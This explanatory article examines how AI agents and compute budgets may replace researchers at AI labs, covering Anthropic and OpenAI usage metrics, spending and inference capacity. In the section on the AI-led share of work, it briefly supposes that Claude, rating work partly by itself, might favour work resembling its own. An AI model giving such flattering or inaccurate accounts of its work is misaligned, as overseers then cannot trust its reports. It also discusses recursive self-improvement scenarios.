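# How AI agents and compute budgets may replace headcount in research labs

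## Staffing a research lab with people and with agents

AI research labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop AI models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data to produce text, code and solutions to problems. Their staff think up new training methods, write the software to carry them out, test the results on large collections of chips and build whatever works into the next model. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, and a lab's headcount was a fair guide to how much research it could do. Since about 2025 the labs have passed a growing share of the work to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, with little human input. Because agents run on chips, a lab's capacity increasingly depends on how many agents it can run and how much computing each one gets.

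### Why labs counted people

Headcount was a natural unit of research capacity because each researcher does a fairly fixed amount of work. Ten more researchers add roughly ten person-days of work each day, whatever else the lab buys. Finding a good researcher takes months, and a new hire needs more months to learn the lab's code and unwritten practices. If one engineer understands why a training system keeps failing, the lab cannot make twenty copies of her when it fails in twenty places at once. Capacity changed slowly, one person at a time, so a manager who knew the size of the staff could guess fairly well how much the lab would get done next quarter.

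Headcount was always a rough measure. Researchers differ enormously in ability, and one with plenty of chips can try more ideas than one without. Headcount also didn't show how researchers spent their time, which matters a good deal for whether a machine can take over their work. In 2024, Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, interviewed researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They reported that engineering tasks such as coding and debugging took up much of their time and stayed central even as they became more senior and took on planning and management.

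Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about automating the company's own work, describes a similar pattern in careers there. New employees carry out tasks that others have specified, such as repairing a broken export button. Later they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and choose the method themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Agents started with the specified tasks and have been moving toward the more senior work.

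### One delegated task

One of the essay's examples shows what delegating work to an agent involves. A routine software upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the programs that repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers so that it does better on its data. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, very little explanation and access to the cluster, the large group of linked chips that runs these jobs. Claude went through the running jobs and tried one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging option that set off the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days of work Anthropic would normally have expected.

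Apart from a little of the engineer's attention, the lab spent only compute on those two hours. Compute is processing capacity on AI chips, which labs measure in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars. Claude had finished its training long before, but running a trained model to produce output, called inference, also uses chips. A model reads and writes text in tokens, small pieces that are often a word or part of one, and each token requires some arithmetic. AI companies therefore charge outside customers by the token. They also use this public rate, the API price, to value what their own agents consume, although their actual cost may differ.

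An agent is such a model running in a loop. Software passes the engineer's request to the model, and the model writes a command, perhaps to open a log file. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next command. A long investigation can repeat this loop hundreds of times, so an agent may use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. To investigate a larger failure than the one at Anthropic, an agent might give each of thirty subagents one setting to check and then compare their reports.

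A lab with free chips can put thirty more agents on a problem without recruiting anyone, and it can release those chips an hour later. This is where agents compare most favourably with hiring. It is harder to say how much labour the thirty agents amount to. One common unit is the agent-workday, which is eight hours of agent running time, whatever the agent achieves. Claude's repair took a quarter of an agent-workday and replaced two or three human workdays, but an agent that spends a whole night on a false lead also uses an agent-workday or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the company's research organisation at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but this ratio doesn't measure how much the agents achieved.

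### The agent's own compute and the compute for its experiments

Diagnosing the crash used two kinds of compute. Claude ran on some chips while it read logs and wrote commands, and it tested its suspicions by running training jobs on others. The inference compute that runs one agent is called compute per agent. The compute a lab uses to train and test models in order to learn something is called experiment compute, and an agent can use a great deal of it with a single short command.

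The split between compute for running agents and compute for experiments varies widely by task. Fixing an export button takes almost nothing but inference. Testing whether a new training method still works in a very large model may take an agent a few minutes to set up and then occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If a lab doubled its agents without adding chips for experiments, most of the agents could end up waiting for chips.

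In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $180 per eight-hour workday. Anthropic does not separate the cost of the agents' inference from the cost of the models they trained, so the $180 can't be used as the price of running an agent, even though it looks very cheap next to a researcher's salary. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic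 sells.

This last difficulty is an old one in the field. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one, and pointed out that some new algorithms work only at large scale. They listed compute for large experiments and the time that experiments take to run among the likely bottlenecks. More agents do not remove either, though better-designed experiments might ease both. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and they were using agents more. But OpenAI acknowledges that the compute available to them had also grown significantly, so the increase cannot be credited to agents alone.

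### Three claims about compute and headcount

"Compute is replacing headcount" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest possibility is that agents add to each researcher's output. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a credible source for this because he adopted the tools late and reluctantly. Until about 2025 he typed all his code by hand, without even autocomplete. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* summarises an interview with MIT Technology Review in which he said that AI now gets through experiments over a weekend that once took him a week of coding. He would still not let it design a complex system. If agents only make each researcher more productive, headcount remains a good measure of a lab's capacity, and a lab that wants to do more research has as much reason to hire as before.

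A bolder claim is that a lab can grow by buying compute instead of hiring. According to The Information, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026 that the company's researchers would soon spend as much on Codex, its coding agent, as the company spends on hiring researchers. Equal spending would not prove that agents replace researchers, since a haulage firm may spend as much on lorries as on drivers and still need a driver for every lorry. If agents make each researcher more valuable, a lab might spend heavily on agents and hire more researchers too. Better evidence would be a lab that kept its staff constant, bought more compute, and expanded its research about as much as a comparable lab that had hired more people.

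Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued at the same conference that AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs, and that researchers will spend more of their time on hypotheses while AI runs the experiments. On this view, compute could replace many hours of research work without replacing the researchers.

The most ambitious claim, much stronger than the one about growth, is that a small staff with enough compute can match a very large one. A lab of 2,000 might find that compute is a good alternative to its next fifty hires and still be unable to manage with 20 people. Pachocki seems to expect this eventually. He told MIT Technology Review that people should stay in charge and set the goals, but that there will be "a whole research lab in a data center". A handful of people could then do what now takes an organisation the size of OpenAI or Google. The prospect plainly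 worries him, since he described the resulting concentration of power as in some ways unprecedented.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The best-known numbers for the small-staff claim come from the three possible futures described at the end of Anthropic's essay. These numbers depend on conditions that people can easily leave out when quoting them.

AI progress might stall if returns to scale diminish, if good research judgment turns out to need a new idea instead of more data and chips, or if chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, and the least likely of the futures it considers, because every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve so far. Even if progress stalls, the company expects today's models to spread through the economy, increasingly allowing a firm of 100 to do the work of a firm of 1,000, with each employee on top of "a pyramid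 of agents".

The figure of 10,000 comes from a scenario in which efficiency gains compound and AI does a substantial part of AI development, while people still set directions and judge results. In this scenario, companies of 100 people "could do the work of" organisations with 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence suggests that "we're likely heading into this scenario", but that judgment covers the scenario as a whole. It says only that companies "could" match those staff numbers, and it gives no calculation. The numbers also refer to companies in general, most of which have no experiments waiting for chips. Anthropic also sells such agents, though it is candid about the obstacles.

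The main one of those obstacles is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose people must do a share *h* of the work at their old pace, and agents do everything else without taking any human time. Each person's output can then rise by a factor of at most 1/*h*. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that means 5%, the limit is a factor of 20, and 100 people can do the work of at most 2,000. To do the work of 10,000, they would have to reduce the human share to 1%, and to do the work of 100,000, to 0.1%. The work of 100,000 is hard to reconcile with people still judging the results, unless agents also make the judging far faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem on a small scale. As agents produced more code, human review became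 a bottleneck, and employees now generate more ideas and new projects than the company has the capacity to pursue.

In the remaining scenario, AI systems build their own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic calls this "plausible". The pace of AI development would then depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems found more efficient ways to use it, while the lab's staff would mostly oversee and verify the work of a "virtual lab". The essay gives no probability for this scenario. A month earlier, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), its co-author Jack Clark, who also co-founded Anthropic, had put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

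### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its earlier goal of a "research intern", a system that works on "well-defined research tasks" under human direction and can handle jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A human intern might need weeks for such jobs, so in this respect the definition sets a higher standard than one would set for an intern. It sets a lower standard in other respects, because somebody has to define the task and the definition doesn't specify what share of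 tasks the system finishes correctly without human intervention. Such a system supports the modest claim that agents add to each researcher's output. Whether a lab could use these systems in place of staff depends on how much staff time they take up.

OpenAI has worded its 2028 goal in several ways. In the October 2025 livestream, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki's goal was a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. Altman and Pachocki (2026) were more guarded the following June, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with the company's own researchers. The September announcement describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Reporting on it for Fortune, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details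 how AI is accelerating its own work*, described a system that would set its own research questions and need less human input to run experiments.

Agents that did a third of OpenAI's research alongside its staff would arguably meet the June target but fall well short of the October one. Only agents that came close to the October target would let a very small staff run a large research programme. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

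## How labs measure the work of agents

Labs mainly measure the work of agents by recording how long agents run, what their tokens would cost at public prices, how many run at once, and what share of the work AI leads. The first three are easy to collect from usage logs, but they mostly measure what a lab puts into research, not what it gets out. OpenAI makes this distinction in its November 2026 report, which lists agent usage under "Inputs" and code, experiments and model capability under "Outputs". The share of work led by AI is a more direct measure of how much research agents do, but it depends on somebody's judgment about who did what.

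Most of the public figures come from OpenAI's reports of September 6 and November 18, 2026. The September spending values below are calculated from the percentage increases OpenAI gave in November.

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median spending per researcher per day, at API prices | over $600 | about $1,480 | $2,400 |
| 90th-percentile spending per researcher per day, at API prices | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |
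| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | not given | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |

In its September report, OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The usage data cover most of the organisation's coding agents but miss some because the tools change quickly.

### Running time

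The simplest measure is running time, counted in agent-workdays. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as many hours as the staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this equals 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human workday. Several agents can accumulate these hours at the same time.

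Researchers averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per day in October, an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That implies a starting point of about half an agent-workday, or four hours. At eight hours per workday, the October average is 45.6 agent-hours a day, which could come from about two agents running around the clock or nearly six running only during office hours. The two patterns would feel quite different to the researcher, who can answer an agent's questions during office hours but probably not overnight.

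In June, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that the top 1% of the company's daily Codex users regularly ran the agent for more than 60 hours a day. Four months later, the average researcher was at about three-quarters of that level. The comparison is loose because the June figure covers active users in every department and a few very heavy users can pull up the October average. Still, agent use that was extreme in June had become fairly ordinary in the research organisation by October.

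The rise from 3.1 to 5.7 is inexact because OpenAI calculated the August figure per workday of human labour and the October figure per researcher per day. If the October average includes weekends, when agents may run while most staff are at home, 5.7 per calendar day would be about 8 per human workday. The figure rose either way, but the increase could be larger than the 84% calculated from the two numbers.

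A bigger difficulty is that the amount of work agents do in an hour of running time varies. OpenAI describes the August figure as agent-workdays "of effort", which makes it sound like labour, but the figure includes wasted hours in full. If OpenAI served the same model twice as fast, its agents could write the same code in half the time, and the number of agent-workdays would fall with no loss of output. A stronger model might get several times as much done in an hour, so an agent-workday in October may not represent the same amount of work as one in August.

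### Spending at API prices

Spending at API prices partly accounts for differences between models, because stronger models usually cost more per token. The figure is still closer to a token count converted to dollars than to a bill, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it pays, as The Rundown AI points out.

According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows median spending near zero through February 2026, at about $50 a day by April and about $150 by June, then flat into July before a steep climb to roughly $600 in August. His best guess is that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, spending may have jumped both because researchers gave a better model more work and because they paid a higher list price for each token.

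According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI similarly said that more activity, more expensive models, and changes in how models and harnesses behave could all contribute to the increase after August. A harness is the software that passes instructions and results between a model and its tools. A new harness that makes the model check every change twice would raise spending even if researchers requested no extra work.

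The heaviest users spend far more than the median researcher. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, refers to researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day", but that figure is the 90th percentile, so one researcher in ten used at least that much. Spending at the 90th percentile was nearly twelve times the median in mid-August, fell to between seven and eight times in September, and rose to almost ten times in October.

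Writing for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson estimates the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* using breakpoint fits, which let the rate change at certain dates. The monthly doubling therefore describes only the recent period. Median spending rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, or about two doublings in two months, which agrees with his estimate. From September to October, however, the median grew by 62%, a rate that doubles it about every six weeks, while spending at the 90th percentile slightly more than doubled.

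Extending this trend very far would be unrealistic. Twelve more monthly doublings would multiply the median by 4,096, to nearly $10 million per researcher per day. Long before then, OpenAI would reach the limits of its chips, its budget or the amount of work its researchers could think of delegating.

### Comparing agents with labour costs

Over a year of 250 working days, the October median for daily spending comes to $600,000 per researcher, up from about $150,000 at the mid-August rate. The 90th percentile comes to $5.75 million. At list price, the median researcher's agents would use $600,000 of tokens a year, as much as the company would spend on a researcher whose salary, shares and overheads total $600,000. Mark Chen's July forecast that spending on Codex would soon match spending on hiring looks quite plausible on these figures, at least if he meant spending at API prices.

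This comparison is useful for budgeting, but it doesn't show whether $600,000 of tokens does as much for a lab as another researcher would. OpenAI approached that question by asking its own staff what they would give up to keep their agents, and 101 responded. The median respondent would in theory give up 40% of the people on their team to have frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would alternatively give up 30% of the team's compute.

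Taken at face value, the headcount answer implies that a team of six with agents is about as good as a team of ten without them. If a team's output is proportional to its size, each of the six does the work of 1.67 people, so agents add 0.67 of a human workday to each researcher's day. The average researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays a day in October, so one agent-workday is worth roughly 12% of a human workday (0.67 / 5.7).

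If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human workday, each researcher with agents would count as 6.7 people, and a team could lose up to 85% of its staff without being worse off. Respondents put the figure at less than half of that.

The 12% is only a guide to the order of magnitude. The trade was hypothetical, and respondents may have been reluctant to say that they would give up most of their colleagues, which would make the estimate too low. It could also be too high, because losing four people out of ten may reduce a team's output by less than 40% if some of them were waiting for chips anyway. If agents are worth either 30% of a team's compute or 40% of its people, then losing a given fraction of the compute would hurt more than losing the same fraction of the staff.

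### Why spending and running time don't give a price

Dividing October spending by agent-workdays does not give a valid wage for an agent, because the spending figure ($2,400) is a median and the workday figure (5.7) is an average. The division gives about $420 per agent-workday, or $53 an hour.

Suppose five researchers run 1, 1, 2, 6 and 20 agent-workdays, each costing $1,000. The median spending is $2,000, but the average running time is six agent-workdays because one person runs 20. Dividing the median spending by the average running time gives $333 per agent-workday, a third of the true price. This error grows as a lab's use becomes more concentrated among a few people, and use at OpenAI is very concentrated.

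A correct calculation needs average spending, but the median and 90th percentile give only a minimum for it. The top tenth of researchers each spent at least $23,000 a day, which adds at least $2,300 to the average. The next four-tenths each spent at least the median of $2,400, which adds at least another $960. Even if the lower half spent nothing, the average was at least $3,260 a day. If the spending and running-time figures cover the same agents and days, an agent-workday cost at least $570 at API prices, or about $71 an hour.

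The true average could be much higher, because the top tenth may spend far more than $23,000 each. Even the true average would mix cheap models with expensive ones, and agents that write constantly with agents that spend much of their time waiting for a program to finish. A lab estimating the cost of its next agent needs figures for the model and kind of task it plans to use.

### Agents running at once

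In October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Total running time doesn't show how many agents run at once, which is usually called concurrency. One agent running for 24 hours and six running together for four hours both add up to three agent-workdays, but the researcher with six has to divide a job into parts or keep several jobs going.

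The peak is the highest number of agents running at once during the day, however briefly. OpenAI counts subagents as well as the agents that researchers start themselves. Suppose a researcher asks one agent to find a bug, and it starts three subagents that each search a different folder for the same five minutes. The peak for that day is four, even if a single agent did everything else and the researcher never knew about the subagents. A high peak can therefore come from a researcher who has learned to manage several agents or from a harness that often splits up tasks.

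Concurrency also doesn't show whether the agents were doing different things. Four agents may be testing four ideas, or making four attempts at the same one so that the researcher can keep the best.

### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how they allocate compute. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

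Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Under this definition, an engineer can still choose the task, give advice along the way and do a substantial part of the work. So Anthropic couldn't necessarily manage with 26% fewer people just because Claude leads 26% of the work.

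The index weights tasks by human working time, which is better than counting tasks or tokens because it keeps many small jobs from dominating the result. If Claude led ten two-hour repairs while a person led one 80-hour project, Claude would have led ten of the eleven tasks but only 20% of the work.

Because the definition uses "most of a task" as a threshold, a small change in Claude's contribution can cause a large change in the index. Suppose Claude did 45% of the work on a large group of similar tasks in February and 55% in August. If "most" means more than half, none of these tasks would count as led in February and all of them would in August, although Claude's share of the work had grown by only 10 percentage points. This could explain some of the rise from under 1% to 26%. The index may also rise more slowly once the tasks near the threshold have crossed it.

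Ratings are the other weak point, because Anthropic relies partly on ones that Claude generates. A model might be generous to work that resembles its own. Even an impartial rater could have trouble because the records are uneven. An agent's log contains every command it ran, but a lunch conversation that settled the whole approach may not be recorded anywhere. If outside evaluators and the people who did the work independently rated a sample of tasks, their ratings would show how large this problem is. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor measures like this one.

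The 26% also isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. Anthropic's index covers research and development work as a whole, while OpenAI's rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers delegated one small job in a hundred and the agents finished every one, the success rate would be 100%, but AI would have done only a tiny share of the work.

OpenAI has not published an equivalent of the index, but it does sort its agents' tokens by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, the largest category was writing research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the tokens that agents wrote. This fits the general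 impression that people still set the direction, but token counts exaggerate how much they do, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may have taken a million tokens.

One of OpenAI's less formal measures is in some ways more convincing because it tracks work that people stopped doing. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to improve other systems. Posts to a main internal technical support channel also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. This is evidence that agents replaced some hours of human help, though it doesn't show whether researchers got equally good answers.

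### Agents outside the labs

The labs are unusual employers because they have early access to models and staff who build agents. The best comparison with everyone else comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated, privacy-protecting system to compare Codex use among people with personal accounts, people in other organisations and OpenAI's own workers. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

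The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who were not software developers. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Concurrent use was much higher among OpenAI's researchers in October, when over two-thirds averaged a daily peak of four or more agents, though their figure includes subagents and the two were measured several months apart. Among Codex users, 26.6% used "skills", which are instructions for complex procedures that people can save and share.

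People also began to ask for bigger jobs. In May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, 70.2% made one of more than an hour and 25.6% made one of more than eight hours. OpenAI used a language model to estimate these times from a random sample of 0.1% of users, and the company treats the results as directional rather than exact. The percentages count requests whether or not the agent completed them, so a user who made a single eight-hour-plus request and got a useless result is included in the 25.6%.

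Inside OpenAI, use increased most among researchers. By June the median researcher's output tokens were 56 times their November 2025 level, compared with 32 times in customer support, 27 times in engineering and 13 times in legal work. These multiples depend heavily on how much people used the tools before. For example, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among individual users but only 12-fold within OpenAI, where many had started earlier.

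Heavy users dominate the study's totals. Codex accounted for more than 85% of output tokens for the average OpenAI worker, with the rest coming from ChatGPT, but 99.8% for the company as a whole. The company-wide share is higher because the people who use Codex most also produce by far the most tokens.

More than a quarter of the work that OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, which may be the most relevant result for headcount. A finance analyst who can write a data tool with an agent may not need to ask an engineer for it, and a count of the engineering department would not include this new capacity.

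### When token spending becomes a target

Token spending is a useful sign of how much people rely on agents, but it becomes much less useful once a manager rewards people for it, because an employee can raise it without doing any more research. She can use the most expensive model for a trivial edit, run five copies of the same search, or leave an agent trying variations of an idea she knows won't work. Someone who learns to do the same job with a tenth of the tokens will appear to be doing less work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people treat it as a target.

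According to The Information, Meta had an internal leaderboard in the spring of 2026 called Claudeonomics, which an employee had built to rank colleagues by the tokens they used. The heaviest users received titles such as "Token Legend", and some employees reportedly kept agents running for hours to increase their totals. Because the rankings were based on token use, they could not distinguish those hours from a run that used as many tokens to solve a real problem. The leaderboard came down soon after the report.

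A research lab has particular reason to avoid such a contest, since the chips that run pointless agents could have run experiments. The researcher who wastes them isn't billed, so the loss falls on whoever was waiting for those chips.

AI companies also have a commercial interest in these numbers. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about how businesses can get more value from its models, where it also explained that usage-based pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value. The figure may be accurate, but a customer who adopts it as a goal will buy more tokens whether or not the agents accomplish anything. A safer goal would be to lower spending per correctly finished task, which rises when agents waste time. However, a lab would then have to check which tasks its agents finished correctly, and that takes more effort than reading a usage log.

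## How many agents a compute budget can run

How many agents a lab can run at once depends on how many tokens its chips produce and how quickly each agent uses them:

agents running at once = chips for inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips for its agents, each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second, and each agent writes 50 tokens per second (these are invented round numbers). Together the chips produce 2 million tokens per second, enough for 40,000 agents.

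The agent's speed in this formula is an average over all its running time, including time spent waiting. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second but spends half its time waiting for programs to finish averages 25, so the same chips could support up to 80,000 such agents.

### Model size and context length

The number of tokens a chip can process per second varies, because some tokens take much more computation than others. For each token, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter (an internal number adjusted during training) it uses. If the hypothetical lab switched to a model that used twice as many parameters per token, and arithmetic limited its chips' speed, it could run 20,000 agents instead of 40,000.

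The length of the context matters even more. The context is all the text a model uses to generate the next token. An agent's context includes its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier commands, so it grows as the agent works.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast the roughly 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Epoch AI calculated the speeds from the chips' specifications and corrected them using 111 test runs of a nearly identical model. The last two columns below divide its totals by the number of chips, and then by 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI treats as about the slowest speed users will accept.

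| Context | Output tokens per second, all chips | Per chip | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5,900 | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1,800 | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 150 | 4 |

A lab with 1,000 of these chips could run about 170,000 agents with short contexts but only about 4,000 with long ones. The real drop is probably smaller, because Epoch AI assumes that every request consists of new text. An agent mostly rereads text from its previous steps, and the lab can cache the results of processing that text. But the cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read it again for each new token.

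In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* attempted a similar calculation for a real company. It estimated from reported chip numbers and message counts that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is 220 million per second, enough to run 4.4 million agents at 50 tokens per second each if none went to customers.

Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI's compute could do. If a person's thinking in a workday amounts to about 240,000 tokens, and an AI token is worth as much as a human one, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI arrived at 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only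 tasks that AI could already do. It assumed OpenAI had 1.1 million chip equivalents, and Epoch AI has more recently put the figure at about 1.7 million. Better chip numbers would not narrow the interval much, because much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens a day's work takes.

### Many slow agents or fewer fast ones

To generate a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. One transfer can serve many agents at once, so labs process agents in batches. In a small batch, each agent gets its tokens quickly, but the chip moves a lot of data to produce few tokens.

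Epoch AI estimates how fast agents run on a rack of 72 chips with contexts of 8,000 tokens. In its simplified model, the time in milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of *B* agents is the larger of 869 + 0.5*B* and 1.5*B*. With 100 agents, each gets about 1,090 tokens per second and the rack produces 109,000. With 870 agents, nearly nine times as many, each is only 30% slower, at about 770 tokens per second, and the rack produces 667,000.

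Beyond about 870 agents, the rack's arithmetic capacity limits its total output, so adding agents slows each one down. Doubling the number to 1,740 would halve each agent's speed. With contexts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches this limit at only 130 agents. Real speeds are far lower than in this idealised model, which leaves out delays such as communication between chips. In spring 2026, Epoch AI found that leading commercial models ran at roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second.

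AI companies offer their customers the same trade between price and speed. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and twice as much in fast mode. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists speeds of up to 2.5 times the usual for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same standard and fast-mode prices as OpenAI charges for Astra, and its fast mode is also up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI discounts eligible background requests by 30% if the customer accepts a two-hour window for the answer, and by 40% for an eight-hour window.

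An agent in fast mode can cost five times as much per hour, since it writes 2.5 times as many tokens at twice the price per token. It finishes sooner, so the whole task costs only twice as much. For the same hourly spending, a lab could run five agents at normal speed.

Fast mode is a better choice than extra agents when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a task takes an agent ten hours of continuous writing and $100 of tokens. Fast mode would cut this to four hours for another $100. Four extra agents would not help if none could start until the first had finished. Saving six hours for $100 makes sense if each hour of delay costs the lab more than about $17. An hour's delay easily costs that much if a researcher can't continue without the answer, or if a group of experiment chips sits idle while the agent decides what to run next.

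If nobody needs the answer before morning, the lab can use the slow, discounted service instead. Fast mode also saves less time when the agent spends much of the task waiting for programs to run. If programs were running for five of those ten hours, fast mode would shorten only the other five, to two, and the task would still take seven hours.

### How much compute to give each agent

The lab also chooses how much compute each agent gets. It can set a model to reason for longer before each step, check its work, or start subagents. Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents. A researcher at the invented lab could take up a fortieth of its capacity by starting one such agent.

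Tests of AI agents usually stop each attempt after a fixed number of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, varied this limit in *More compute, more capability* (2026), using tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. It recorded how many tasks the agents solved at each token budget, how reliably they solved them, how many tokens they used and how difficult the hardest solved tasks were. An agent could use a larger budget for one longer attempt or several separate attempts.

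In most of these fields, the agents kept improving well beyond the usual limits. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. The exception was healthcare, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it wrote.

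The researchers then compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would take. They used 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. For each task, they took the successful attempt by any model that used the fewest tokens. Token use follows a power law in human time with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so if a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent needs five to ten times as many tokens.

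AISI adds that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are probably best read as loose orders of magnitude, because they rise much faster than the exponent allows. A 40-hour week should need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. One long exercise that AISI describes fits the power law better. It would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. The relationship is noisy, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

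Newer models gained more from a larger budget in absolute terms. AISI measured this with the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. When AISI raised the budget for cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models at the current frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The proportional gains were fairly similar, at six and seven times, but the frontier models gained about 12 hours, compared with a little over three for the earlier model.

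A likely reason is that extra tokens help only if the agent keeps making progress. A weaker model may repeat a failed approach until its budget runs out, while a stronger one more often detects the mistake and tries something else. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

If a lab has a fixed supply of tokens, raising the budget for each attempt from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens could cut the number of attempts to a twentieth. That would waste tokens on two-hour tasks that agents already finish, but it may be the only way to get a 14-hour task done.

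### The budget at which people become the better buy

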